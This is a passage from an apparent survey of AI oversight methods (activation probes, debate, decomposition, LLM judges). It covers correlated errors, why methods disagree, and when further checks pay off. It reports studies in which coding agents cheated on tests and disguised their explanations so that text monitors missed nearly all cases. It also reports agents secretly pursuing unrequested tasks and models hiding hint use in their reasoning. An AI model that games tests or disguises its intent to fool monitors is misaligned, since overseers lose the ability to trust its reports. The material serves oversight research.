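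Two methods are in *false agreement* when they accept the same false claim, just as when they pass the same bad output. The earlier formula for shared misses gives the rate of false agreement, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each method accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Independent methods would both accept a share p₁p₂ of false claims, and positive correlation raises that share. If one method accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both would accept 0.5% if their errors were independent, and 5% if the first method accepted every false claim that the second did.

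A second quantity, *coverage*, is the share of the more accurate method's errors that the other method exposes by disagreeing:

coverage = 1 − false agreement / min(p₁, p₂)

In the running example, A misses 200 of 1,000 bad outputs. If A's and B's errors are independent, B also misses 60 of those 200 and catches the other 140, so coverage is 70%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, both miss 106, and coverage falls to 47%.

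Across all pairs of probes, coverage averaged 43% with one type of probe and 39% with another. So when the better probe wrongly accepted a claim, the other probe rejected it in about two cases out of five. A developer who looked only for disagreements would have missed the rest of these errors.

Coverage measures what the second method adds, so it can be low even when few false claims get through. With the first type of probe, at least one of the two probes rejected about 91% of false claims, and both accepted the remaining 9.1%. But the better probe would have rejected most of that 91% on its own.

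Coverage also leaves out false alarms on good outputs, because it is calculated only from false claims. A second method that decided by tossing a coin would expose half of the better method's errors, more than the real probes managed on average, but it would also flag half of all good outputs. Coverage is therefore of little use for judging a second method unless one also knows how often the two methods disagree about good outputs.

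### Probes, text and model families

A probe uses a model's activations, while a text verdict comes from its output, so one might expect probes on two models to share fewer errors than the models' text verdicts do. When Gorbett and colleagues compared the two methods, the models answered "Yes" so readily that both text verdicts in a pair accepted 30.2% of false claims. To make the comparison fair, the researchers moved the text thresholds until text verdicts and probes accepted the same share of claims overall. The table shows the results for the type of probe with 43% coverage.

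| Pair | Overlap expected by chance | Added by correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two text verdicts | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Two probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from less chance overlap between errors, because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent, with an average correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for text. False agreement fell from 21.0% to 10.2% on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, but there was no clear difference on simple factual statements. The probes also had an advantage, because the researchers trained them on labelled claims but used no training for the text verdicts.

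This comparison pairs probes with probes and text with text, so it does not measure how often a probe exposes an error in a text verdict, which a developer running both would want to know. A separate check compared probes with models' stated confidence on the claims where each model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, the probe separated true claims from false ones better, raising the AUROC by 0.18 for the median model. On three of the other datasets, the median gain was about 0.05 or less. This suggests that a probe may add most to a text verdict where the model is often confidently wrong.

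In the probe experiments, choosing models from different families made errors less correlated but barely changed the rate of false agreement. The average correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 for one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 for the other. False agreement went from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type and from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second.

This is because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement under the formula, so reducing correlation by a quarter removes about one percentage point. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, mostly for reasons other than correlation. Choosing the least correlated pair can increase false agreement if its members are inaccurate. On the simple factual statements, the least correlated pair of probes had 4.9% false agreement, compared with 0.6% for the best pair.

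Kohli found something similar among the nine judges. Pairs of models from the same company had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

These results support choosing a second method by measuring its errors on realistic cases, since a different brand name is weak evidence that the two methods err independently. Neither experiment included a different kind of method, such as a debate, so the results do not rule out large gains from one.

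### Finding errors among the agreements

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that both methods make, but their scores may still help find it. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by how close the less confident probe came to rejecting them. This ranking needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. Its AUROC for picking out the false claims was 0.71 with one type of probe and 0.77 with the other. Among the tenth of accepted claims closest to rejection, 23% were false, compared with 10% in a random selection.

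They also trained a classifier to recognise shared errors. With the first type of probe, it reached an AUROC of 0.82 when the training and test claims came from the same dataset, but only about 0.65 on datasets it had not seen. Unseen datasets are the realistic case, since a developer who could label the outputs in question would not need the classifier. A more accurate probe trained only to tell true claims from false ones did best within a dataset, with an AUROC of 0.90. Much of the apparent problem with agreement therefore came from inaccurate probes.

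Researchers can also prove that some shared errors exist by finding contradictory claims that both methods accept, without needing to know which claims are true.

### Similar mistakes in better models

If errors overlap more as models improve, disagreement will become a less useful sign. Two large studies from 2025 looked for such a trend.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had to separate similar mistakes from plain accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure therefore compares the observed agreement with the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

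similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The similarity measure is 0 for models that agree no more than chance would predict and 1 for models that always agree. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities models give each option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both multiple-choice tests. Models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

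*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they chose randomly among the wrong options. For 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

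Shared errors affect verdicts as well as answers, because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model will tend to mark it correct. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B grade free-text answers without an answer key. It accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the same questions, with 51% correct against 41%. All nine judges in the experiment favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

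More similar mistakes need not mean more undetected errors. If two methods have the same miss rate p, the formula for coverage simplifies to

coverage = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)

Suppose two methods each miss 20% of bad outputs and their errors have a correlation of 0.25. Both miss the same output in 8% of cases, so coverage, the share of each method's misses that disagreement exposes, is 60%. Now suppose each method improves until it misses 5%, while the correlation rises to 0.5. Both then miss 2.6% of bad outputs, but coverage falls to about 48%. The developer would be safer overall because fewer bad outputs get through, but would have less reason to be reassured when the methods agree, because disagreement exposes a smaller share of each method's remaining errors.

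### Open-ended questions

Most of the tests so far offer a fixed set of answers, which may make disagreement seem to catch more errors than it would otherwise. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a large group was wrong about the same question. The group included models from early and mid-2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, there was no multiple-choice question that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the options and asked 79 of the same questions again, there were 10 (12.7%) that every model got wrong.

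Guessing probably explains part of the difference. If dozens of models choose from a short list of options, one of them is likely to be right by luck, and its vote then appears as a disagreement. Lucky guesses are much less likely on open questions.

The figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 22%. Five language models graded the open answers. They mostly agreed with one another, but given Kohli's results, this is only limited reassurance. Chen also counted wrong answers without checking whether they matched, and models that gave different wrong answers would still visibly disagree. Even so, most outputs that need oversight are more like open answers than multiple-choice ones, so a developer should be cautious about applying results from multiple-choice tests to them.

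Correlations between pairs of methods do not determine how often three or more methods fail together. In the same experiment, all 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. If three methods each miss half of the bad outputs and no two methods' errors are correlated, the share that all three miss could be as high as a quarter or as low as zero. A developer with three or more methods therefore has to count the joint failures directly.

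### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have run debate, decomposition and probes on the same outputs and counted the errors they share. Researchers have mostly tested each approach separately or compared closely related ones. For instance, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares how accurate the judge is with debate, with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, and with no help. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argued that the field had no systematic way to compare such methods and built a benchmark to do so, but their demonstration covers only debate.

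Comparisons of probes with text monitors come closer to answering this question. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models at recognising conversations where a mistake could do serious harm. It leaves open whether only a probe could detect some dangerous states. The experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues seems to include such a case, in which two denials were identical but one was honest and the other was a lie.

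Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran probes and text monitors on the same transcripts of AI agents, some of which were secretly pursuing a task the user had not requested. The monitors saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning. At thresholds where each method flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on the Qwen3.5-397B agent outperformed a monitor based on Kimi K3 by 25 to 28 percentage points in the share of steps flagged after the secret task had begun. The probe must therefore have flagged at least a quarter of those steps while the monitor passed them. These totals don't show how many steps only the monitor flagged, and that number determines whether the monitor is worth running alongside the probe.

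The missing experiment would record every method's verdict on each output, good or bad. With debate, decomposition and a probe, there are eight possible combinations of verdicts, and the experiment would count how often each occurs among the bad outputs and among the good ones.

It would also need a large number of bad outputs. If the best method misses 20 out of 100, the estimate of coverage depends on those 20 cases. If true coverage were 40%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The outputs should also come from AI systems doing realistic work. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims, and they warn that errors may be more correlated when one model checks what another has written.

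## Why do two methods disagree about the same output?

If a probe flags the valve analysis and a debate passes it, the engineering firm needs to know why before choosing a response. For example, rerunning the simulations will not help if the methods differ only over what counts as a safe pressure, nor will rewording the question if the analysis conceals something. Five causes are common: the case is ambiguous, one method is stricter, the methods use different evidence, one method is unreliable for this kind of case, or the output hides something that only one method can detect. Each cause leaves signs, though some signs fit more than one cause.

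### The case is ambiguous

Some outputs have no clear right verdict. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about material fatigue from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard test questions. Answering it required an assumption about the maximum number of load cycles. The official answer assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that chose it would be wrong by the answer key however good its reasoning.

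If ambiguity causes many disagreements, different judges should disagree about the same cases. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this on 14 tasks from political science, such as deciding whether a text was about taxes. For each task, 13 language models and the three researchers labelled 100 texts from the same written instructions, and the researchers did not discuss difficult cases. They measured disagreement among the models as

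2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of models that answer "yes". This is the chance that two models picked at random give different answers, if the same model can come up twice. In the seven tasks where people agreed most, it was 7.5% for texts on which all three people agreed and 25% for texts on which they split. In the other seven tasks it rose from 8.5% to 24%.

People can disagree about a text because it is difficult, even if it has only one correct reading. Changing the instructions gives better evidence of ambiguity than disagreement alone. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then had everyone label the texts again. Agreement among the three human labelers rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labelers had an advantage because they had seen the texts before and written the new instructions. But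 most of the recent models also came to agree better with them, while two small, older models did worse.

An investigator can suspect ambiguity when people and unrelated models also disagree about an output, when a small change in wording reverses the verdict, or when the criteria are vague. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that safety judges agreed most about explicit features of a reply, such as whether it refused a request for violent content.

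Agreement among models does not prove that a case is clear, though. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners marked essays from the Thai bar exam and split two to one over a point that the rules left open. Of 26 language models, 22 marked the disputed answers roughly as the majority did, and only one came close to the third examiner. Someone who consulted only the models would have seen near consensus. Benchmarks can also hide ambiguity if they combine people's labels into one "correct" label. According to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), this often makes language models appear to match or surpass human raters.

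A clearer definition of a bad output helps only a method that takes written instructions. The firm could tell a debate judge that "safe" means safe for continuous operation at the plant's highest temperature, but it would have to retrain the probe with new labels to change the probe's definition.

### One method is stricter

Two methods can look for the same problem but require different amounts of evidence before they flag it. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) had three language models judge whether AI answers about business documents contained statements that experts had listed. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the statements, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%. Claude and Gemini disagreed about 22.1% of the statements, and the pass rates imply that Claude passed and Gemini failed almost all of those.

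This suggests a simple calculation. If one method flags more outputs than another, the two must disagree at least as often as their flag rates differ. The share of disagreement that a difference in strictness could account for is therefore

difference in flag rates / rate of disagreement

For Claude and Gemini, this share is 21.8 / 22.1, or 99%. In the earlier example with independent errors, method A flags 2.08% of outputs, method B flags 1.07%, and they disagree on 3.0%, so the share is about a third. The other two thirds of the disagreements are split equally between outputs that only A flags and outputs that only B flags, which a difference in strictness alone would not produce.

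When judges differ mainly in strictness, a majority vote tends to match the verdict of the middle one. In the comparison Shaik and colleagues used to test a panel of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4, the three pairs of judges disagreed on 22.0%, 14.0% and 11.1% of statements. Each split vote produces two disagreeing pairs, so the panel split on half the sum of these rates, or about 23.5% of statements. Claude and Gemini disagreed with each other on 22.0%, so they outvoted GPT-5.4 on only about 1.5%. GPT-5.4 alone would therefore have given the panel's verdict more than 98% of the time, although Shaik and colleagues argue for keeping all three judges because no pair settles every case.

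A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its strictness. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 designs with accuracies between 92.7% and 98.3% and found large differences in leniency. Replacing a basic prompt with a long, detailed one reduced the leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%. Strictness also can't be inferred from the developer, since Gemini 3.7 Flash was extremely lenient in these tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strictest judge in the office benchmark.

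Changing the instructions can show how much of a disagreement comes from strictness. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), more lenient rules changed 32% to 71% of four models' verdicts, and at least 99% of the changes were from unsafe to safe. Verdicts on ambiguous cases changed more often than verdicts on clear ones, by 3 to 20 percentage points. Strictness and ambiguity therefore often combine to cause disagreement, because a small difference in standards matters most in borderline cases.

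If one method flags nearly all the disputed outputs, it may be stricter than the other, but this doesn't show which method is right. The same pattern occurs when one method is better at finding errors or has more evidence. To check, the investigator can adjust the thresholds until both methods flag the same share of outputs. If most of the disagreements disappear, strictness was probably the cause. If most remain, something else is causing them.

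### The methods have different evidence

Even two copies of the same monitor can disagree if they receive different information. Yeadon and colleagues showed this with 237 solutions to 79 physics questions, which three language models had written in numbered steps. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. Eight monitors looked for errors, first without the correct answer and then with it. Their instructions included a warning that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

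The monitors flagged 30 percentage points more of the wrong-answer solutions when they knew the correct answer. They flagged 8 points fewer of the flawed solutions with the right answer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3. The experiment therefore gives no sign that knowing the correct answer helped with these solutions, but does not establish that it did harm. Most of the errors in these solutions were also minor, and only two undermined the argument for the answer.

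To isolate the effect more clearly, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they told seven of the monitors that the final answer in each wrong-answer solution was correct. The monitors flagged these solutions at a rate 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. When a monitor had previously found the exact step containing the first error, it now passed the solution 55% of the time, compared with 1% when it had the true answer.

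The researchers also gave the monitors false reference answers to compare with sound solutions, which raised flagging by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a correct step in the middle of the reasoning rather than the final answer. The explanation given with a flag can therefore misidentify what caused it. False reference answers also occur by accident. Of the 99 exam questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had an official answer that was wrong or physically defective.

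Monitors may also read different parts of what a model writes. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer. In 10,506 cases the model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young then searched the model's reasoning and its final answer separately for words related to the hint.

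| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A monitor that searched the reasoning for hint-related words, such as "source" and "pattern", would disagree with one that searched the final answer in about 56% of cases. In almost all of these, the reasoning monitor would flag the output and the answer monitor would pass it. The true share of cases in which only the reasoning mentions a hint could be lower, because these words can appear in a long chain of reasoning without referring to a hint, or higher, because a model can mention a hint in other words. The share of cases with hint words only in the reasoning ranged from 20% to 95% across the models, so one model's figure would be a poor estimate for another.

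These one-way disagreements look just like a difference in strictness. To check whether missing evidence is the cause, the investigator can give both monitors the same text, including the reasoning. If the monitor that had read only the answer now flags the output, missing evidence was the cause. If it still passes the output, it may be more lenient than the other monitor or unable to recognise the problem.

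The method with more evidence is not always right. *No One Monitor Fits All* compared several ways of monitoring AI agents and found that blind debate, in which the judge read the debaters' arguments but not the record of what the agent wrote and did, had the best average results. The benefit depended on the monitoring model. Blind debate raised GPT-4o's AUROC by 0.31, while reading the record directly was enough for GPT-5.

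### One method is outside its competence

A method can be reliable on the cases its developers tested and unreliable on others. Kramár and colleagues found that unfamiliar kinds of data remain difficult for both their probes and classifiers based on language models. If the firm's probe was trained on short chat replies, it might give a forty-page engineering analysis a high score for reasons unrelated to honesty, and the firm could not tell this from the score alone.

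The firm can check by running the probe on engineering reports it already trusts. Suppose the probe is method A from the running example, which usually flags 80% of bad outputs and 2% of good ones. If it flagged 30% of the trusted reports and still caught 80% of bad ones, the likelihood ratio of a flag would fall from 40 to less than 3. Most of the apparent conflict with the debate would then come from the probe often flagging good engineering reports.

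Debates fail in a different way, because a judge may reward persuasion. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that winning was the primary objective, recommended "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric", and forbade them to concede. One debater therefore had to keep defending the false statement even after the other had refuted it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) studied a system in which several AI judges discuss a verdict, and found that discussion made the verdicts less robust. The paper suggests that a confident-sounding judge can win others over with a fallacious argument, and that an argument made early can dominate the rest of the discussion. This explanation rests on individual cases, so it is only plausible.

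There is also evidence for the premise behind debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. However, the second speaker had an advantage when the debaters took turns, and arguments that went against the model's own beliefs tended to be rated higher in direct comparisons. Repeating the debate with the speakers in the opposite order is a practical test. If the verdict changes, it depended at least partly on the format and not on the valve analysis.

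Decomposition can miss an error that lies in how the parts fit together. Suppose the valve analysis includes a correct simulation at the higher pressure and another at the plant's highest temperature. A checker could approve each one even though the firm never simulated the two conditions together, and the valve might fail only under both. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) calls this an aggregation failure, in which the evidence covers each part of a claim but does not support their combination. A set of true statements can also lead a reader to a false conclusion. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it reviewed that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

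Checking a claim as a whole can miss an unsupported part. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a claim that, in nerve cells, the gene variant APOE4 increased the production of one protein, chemically changed another, and caused certain cells to degenerate. A model that checked the whole claim found it supported, probably because most of it was. After the researchers split the claim, the model approved the first two parts and correctly rejected the third.

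The pattern of verdicts on the parts can help locate the failure. If every part passes but a check of the whole fails, the investigator should look at how the parts combine. If one part fails but the whole passes, the check of the whole may have overlooked that part.

### The output hides something

A probe might flag the valve analysis because the model is concealing something. This is the most worrying explanation, but a probe's success where a text monitor fails does not establish it. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) examined this problem using 1,095 records of coding agents that had passed an automated test without doing the intended work. In about 77% of them, the agent's commands revealed the cheating. In the other 23%, a monitor that could read the agent's explanations caught the cheating, but one that read only the commands and their results missed it.

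The researchers had another model rewrite the explanations to sound well intentioned, without changing any command or result. On a sample from the 23%, the share that a monitor caught fell from 96% to 4%. The rewritten explanations described what had happened about as accurately as the originals and were misleading only about the agent's intent, so a monitor told to compare the explanations with the actions found no contradiction. Even a monitor told to ignore the explanations gave the same actions an average suspicion score of 0.14 after the rewriting, down from 0.84.

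Shiromani and Richter then trained probes on the activations of two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, acting as monitors. The probes distinguished disguised cheating from honest work with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98, compared with 0.57 and 0.69 for the models' own verdicts. The monitors may have recognised the cheating but failed to report it, though these scores alone don't prove that.

To test this, the researchers added obvious sabotage: a command that deleted the tests. Monitors caught it every time, whether or not the explanation was innocent, so an innocent explanation did not stop them from reporting clear evidence. But the probes' advantage was on cases without such evidence. In those cases, a monitor could have recognised a problem and not reported it, or it could have made a reasonable judgement from a record that looked innocent. This test cannot distinguish between the two, so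 the probes' advantage remains unexplained.

Another possible explanation is that the probe used differences unrelated to cheating, since it learned from labelled examples and could use anything that separated the two groups of records. Given only the agent's actions, the probe on the 8B model reached an AUROC of 0.78, so much of its advantage came from the rewritten explanations. It may have partly learned to recognise rewritten text. The identical denials in the experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues are better evidence of something hidden, because a probe separates them even though their wording is the same.

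Evidence from outside the transcript is more useful for checking whether a flag is right. When Shiromani and Richter gave a monitor a genuine solution to compare with the agent's work, it caught 48% of the disguised cases. A monitor that had seen two examples of the disguise caught only 20%. For the valve analysis, the equivalent would be the simulation software's log. If the log lists two runs and the analysis reports three, the firm has confirmed that the analysis contains a false statement without interpreting the probe.

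This kind of concealment was rare in tests of live agents, even though the researchers told the agents to cheat and to describe their work innocently. The agents cheated in 127 runs, and a monitor with a threshold set on each agent's honest work caught all of them. It still caught 124 after the researchers rewrote the explanations. The near-total failure on the earlier records therefore shows what a successful disguise could do, but it doesn't measure how often agents currently manage one.

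### Stegenga on conflicting evidence

Knowing why two methods disagree does not settle how much weight each should get. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, argues that scientists have no agreed general rule for weighing and combining conflicting results. Philosophers often say that a hypothesis is better supported, or more *robust*, when several independent methods confirm it. Stegenga accepts that such agreement is valuable, but argues that in practice methods usually conflict.

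Stegenga distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In *inconsistency*, one method supports a hypothesis and another supports its opposite. In *incongruity*, the methods produce results so different in kind that comparing them requires further assumptions, which may be doubtful. The valve dispute could be either. If one method judged correctness and the other judged honesty, their verdicts bear on the same question only if we assume some relation between correctness and honesty.

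Stegenga's example is how influenza spreads. Doctors' experience and the pattern of outbreaks suggested close contact, while mathematical models and some animal studies suggested that the virus could travel through the air. Health authorities had to decide whether hospital staff needed simple surgical masks or expensive fitted ones. British guidance cited the "balance of evidence" but did not explain how to weigh it. Investigators can reduce a conflict by treating some evidence as less relevant, but they need a reason to prefer the rest. Adding results from another method may only increase the conflict. Stegenga concludes that in such cases robustness is "worse than useless", because the variety of evidence created the problem.

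One reply is that robustness can be a goal of inquiry even when investigators cannot use it as a rule for reaching a verdict. When methods conflict, at least one assumption needs attention, and trying to bring the methods into agreement can reveal which one. In the experiments with clearer instructions and swapped reference answers, the researchers did this by changing one condition and observing whether the verdicts changed.

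AI oversight also has an advantage over the influenza case. A developer who has measured the methods' verdict patterns on many outputs with known answers can use Bayes' rule to combine their verdicts on a new output, without deciding whether debates in general deserve more weight than probes. Stegenga's problem still arises when the known cases do not resemble the new one, because someone must then judge which past results are relevant.

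Even a well-measured predictive value is an average over disagreements with different causes. In the running example, 1.2% of the outputs that only A flags are bad, but the figure could be much lower when the material is unfamiliar to A and much higher when a log contradicts the text. The signs below help separate these groups. An output can have more than one cause of disagreement, so finding a sign of one does not rule out the others.

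| Cause | Sign | Sensible first step |
|---|---|---|
| The case is ambiguous | People and unrelated models also split, or small changes in wording reverse the verdict | Define a bad output more precisely and judge the output again |
| One method is stricter | Nearly all disagreements go the same way and most disappear when both methods flag the same share of outputs | Compare the methods at matched flag rates, then choose a standard based on known cases |
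| The methods have different evidence | A verdict changes when a method receives the other's evidence | Give both methods the same evidence, after checking any reference answer |
| A probe is on unfamiliar material | It flags many trusted outputs of the same kind | Measure its false-positive rate on those outputs |
| Persuasion swayed a debate judge | The verdict changes with the speaking order | Repeat the debate in the opposite order and check the decisive claim |
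| Decomposition missed an error across parts | Every part passes but the whole fails | Check the assumptions that connect the parts |
| The output hides something | A probe or a reasoning monitor flags an innocent-looking output, and outside evidence supports the flag | Compare the output with logs, files or a fresh run of the work |

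## What can further automated checks settle?

Most of the first steps in that table are automated checks. When two methods disagree, a further check is worth running only if at least one of its possible results would change what the firm does. If the firm will try the valve on a test rig whatever a third method's result, it has no reason to run that method, however accurate it is. A firm may be tempted to run it anyway, because automated checks cost little compared with an engineer's time.

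### What a check is worth

Decision theory turns this rule into a quantity, the *value of information*:

value of a check = expected loss of the best response without the check − expected loss of the best response with it

The second term is an average over the check's possible results, assuming the best response to each. If the same response is best for every result, the two terms are equal and the check has no value.

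Language models often buy checks that aren't worth the cost. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) put seven models in simulated projects with unreliable partners and calculated the best decision at every step. In 74 scenarios, a model could pay to test a partner's work before going ahead, and in 32 of those the best choice was not to test. Six of the seven models repeatedly tested anyway. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have brought no benefit even if they had been free. In another case, a test that cost 0.30 reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. An AI agent that decides for itself when to double-check may therefore waste a lot of money, though one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose almost perfectly.

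In the running example, methods A and B disagree on 29,950 of a million outputs, and 380 of those are bad. Suppose the developer has a method C with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, whose errors are independent of A's and B's. The developer runs C on the disputed outputs and drops the ones it passes. C flags 266 of the 380 bad outputs and about 1,479 of the 29,570 good ones, so about 1,745 outputs remain. About 15% of these are bad, compared with 1.3% of all the disputed outputs. However, the dropped outputs include 114 bad ones.

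Using C as a tie-breaker amounts to a majority vote among the three methods. Including the outputs that A and B both flag, the vote catches 826 of the 1,000 bad outputs with about 1,700 false alarms, while A alone catches 800 with nearly 20,000 false alarms.

Whether C is worth running depends on the stakes. Suppose the developer can only use or withhold an output, and using a bad one does K times as much harm as withholding a good one. Among disputed outputs, there are about 5.6 good ones for each bad one if C flags them, and about 246 if C passes them. The developer should therefore use even flagged outputs if K is below 5.6, and withhold even passed outputs if K is above 246, so C can change the decision only when K is between those values.

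At K = 50, the best policy without C is to use all the disputed outputs, which causes 380 × 50 = 19,000 units of harm. If the developer instead withholds the outputs C flags, the harm is 1,479 units from good outputs withheld plus 114 × 50 = 5,700 from bad ones used, or about 7,200 in total. C therefore prevents about 0.39 units of harm per output checked, and is worth running if each check costs less than that.

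### Why correlated errors shrink the gain

Either A or B has made an error on every disputed output. A third method that tends to make the same errors will therefore do worse on these outputs than its overall accuracy suggests.

Suppose C's misses and false alarms both have a correlation of 0.25 with A's, the same value as in the earlier example, while B's errors remain independent of A's and C's. C still flags 5% of all good outputs, but it now flags 43% of those that A flags.

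| Disputed outputs that C flags | C independent of A | Correlation of 0.25 with A |
|---|---|---|
| A and C flag, B passes | 1,157, of which 15% bad | 8,715, of which 2% bad |
| B and C flag, A passes | 588, of which 17% bad | 479, of which 14% bad |
| Total | 1,745, of which 15% bad | 9,194, of which 2.7% bad |

C's support for A is now very weak evidence, because C tends to raise the same false alarms as A, but its support for B is nearly as informative as before. A developer choosing a tie-breaker should therefore look for one whose errors differ from those of both methods in the dispute.

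### Cascades

The example so far runs A and B on everything, which is expensive if one of them is a debate. A *cascade* runs a cheap method on everything and a costlier one only where the cheap one is unsure:

1. A probe scores every output.
2. If the score is below a lower threshold, the output passes. If it is above an upper threshold, the system flags it.
3. If the score falls in between, the system sends the output to a costlier model, usually a language model that reads the text.
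4. The costlier model's verdict replaces the probe's, or the system averages the two scores.

A cascade reveals only some of the disagreements between the two methods, because the more expensive model never checks outputs that the probe is confident about, even when the probe is wrong.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* compares several versions of steps 2 to 4. The researchers ranked conversations by probe score and sent a fixed percentage to a language model. They tried sending those with the highest scores, the lowest scores, and the scores closest to the median. They used the median rather than 0.5 because a probe score of 0.5 did not mean a 50% chance that the conversation was high-stakes. For the final score, they tried averaging the probe's and the language model's scores, taking the larger, and keeping only the language model's. Sending the conversations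 closest to the median and averaging the two scores worked most consistently.

Cascading typically matched a language model's performance at a third to a half of the cost. For example, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well when it judged only 40% of conversations as when it judged them all. No cascade outperformed the best monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B that judged every conversation.

The researchers do not recommend choosing cases this way in real deployments. One problem is that half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell roughly at the boundary between the two groups. If only 1 output in 1,000 is bad, the output with the median score is an ordinary good one, and the language model would review cases that were never in doubt.

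Kramár and colleagues avoided this by choosing the two thresholds on a separate set of examples. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash also gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Beyond the best setting, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

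A probe's uncertainty shows where it might be wrong, but not whether the costlier model would be right. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, trained a second probe to predict the difference

v = P_costly(y) − P_probe(y)

where y is the correct label and each P is the probability that the method gives to it. This comes close to estimating the value of information for each case. In one example, the first probe correctly rated a medical note about a wrist scan as low-stakes. Routing by uncertainty sent the note to the language model, which got it wrong. In another, the probe was confidently wrong about a request for ways to damage someone's car, so routing by uncertainty never sent it on. The second probe made the right choice in both cases.

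When the system could send at most 35% of cases to a strong language model, the new method raised the AUROC by 4.0 points over routing by uncertainty. With a language model weaker than the probe and a limit of 80%, the method sent only about 35% of cases, where a fixed quota would have sent the full 80%, because further calls did not improve the results.

The running cost of a cascade depends mainly on the good outputs, since there are so many of them. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model had to judge the 25.8% of AI agents' steps that a rule-based filter could not confidently classify. That share depended on how complicated the harmless work was, not on how many agents misbehaved. A developer whose models rarely misbehave will therefore not pay much less for a cascade.

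### When both stages make the same mistakes

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against expecting cascades to improve accuracy. It compares each of two *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models on 5,003 judgements about essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had also rated. Decision models choose among fixed answers and report their confidence but write no text. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much.

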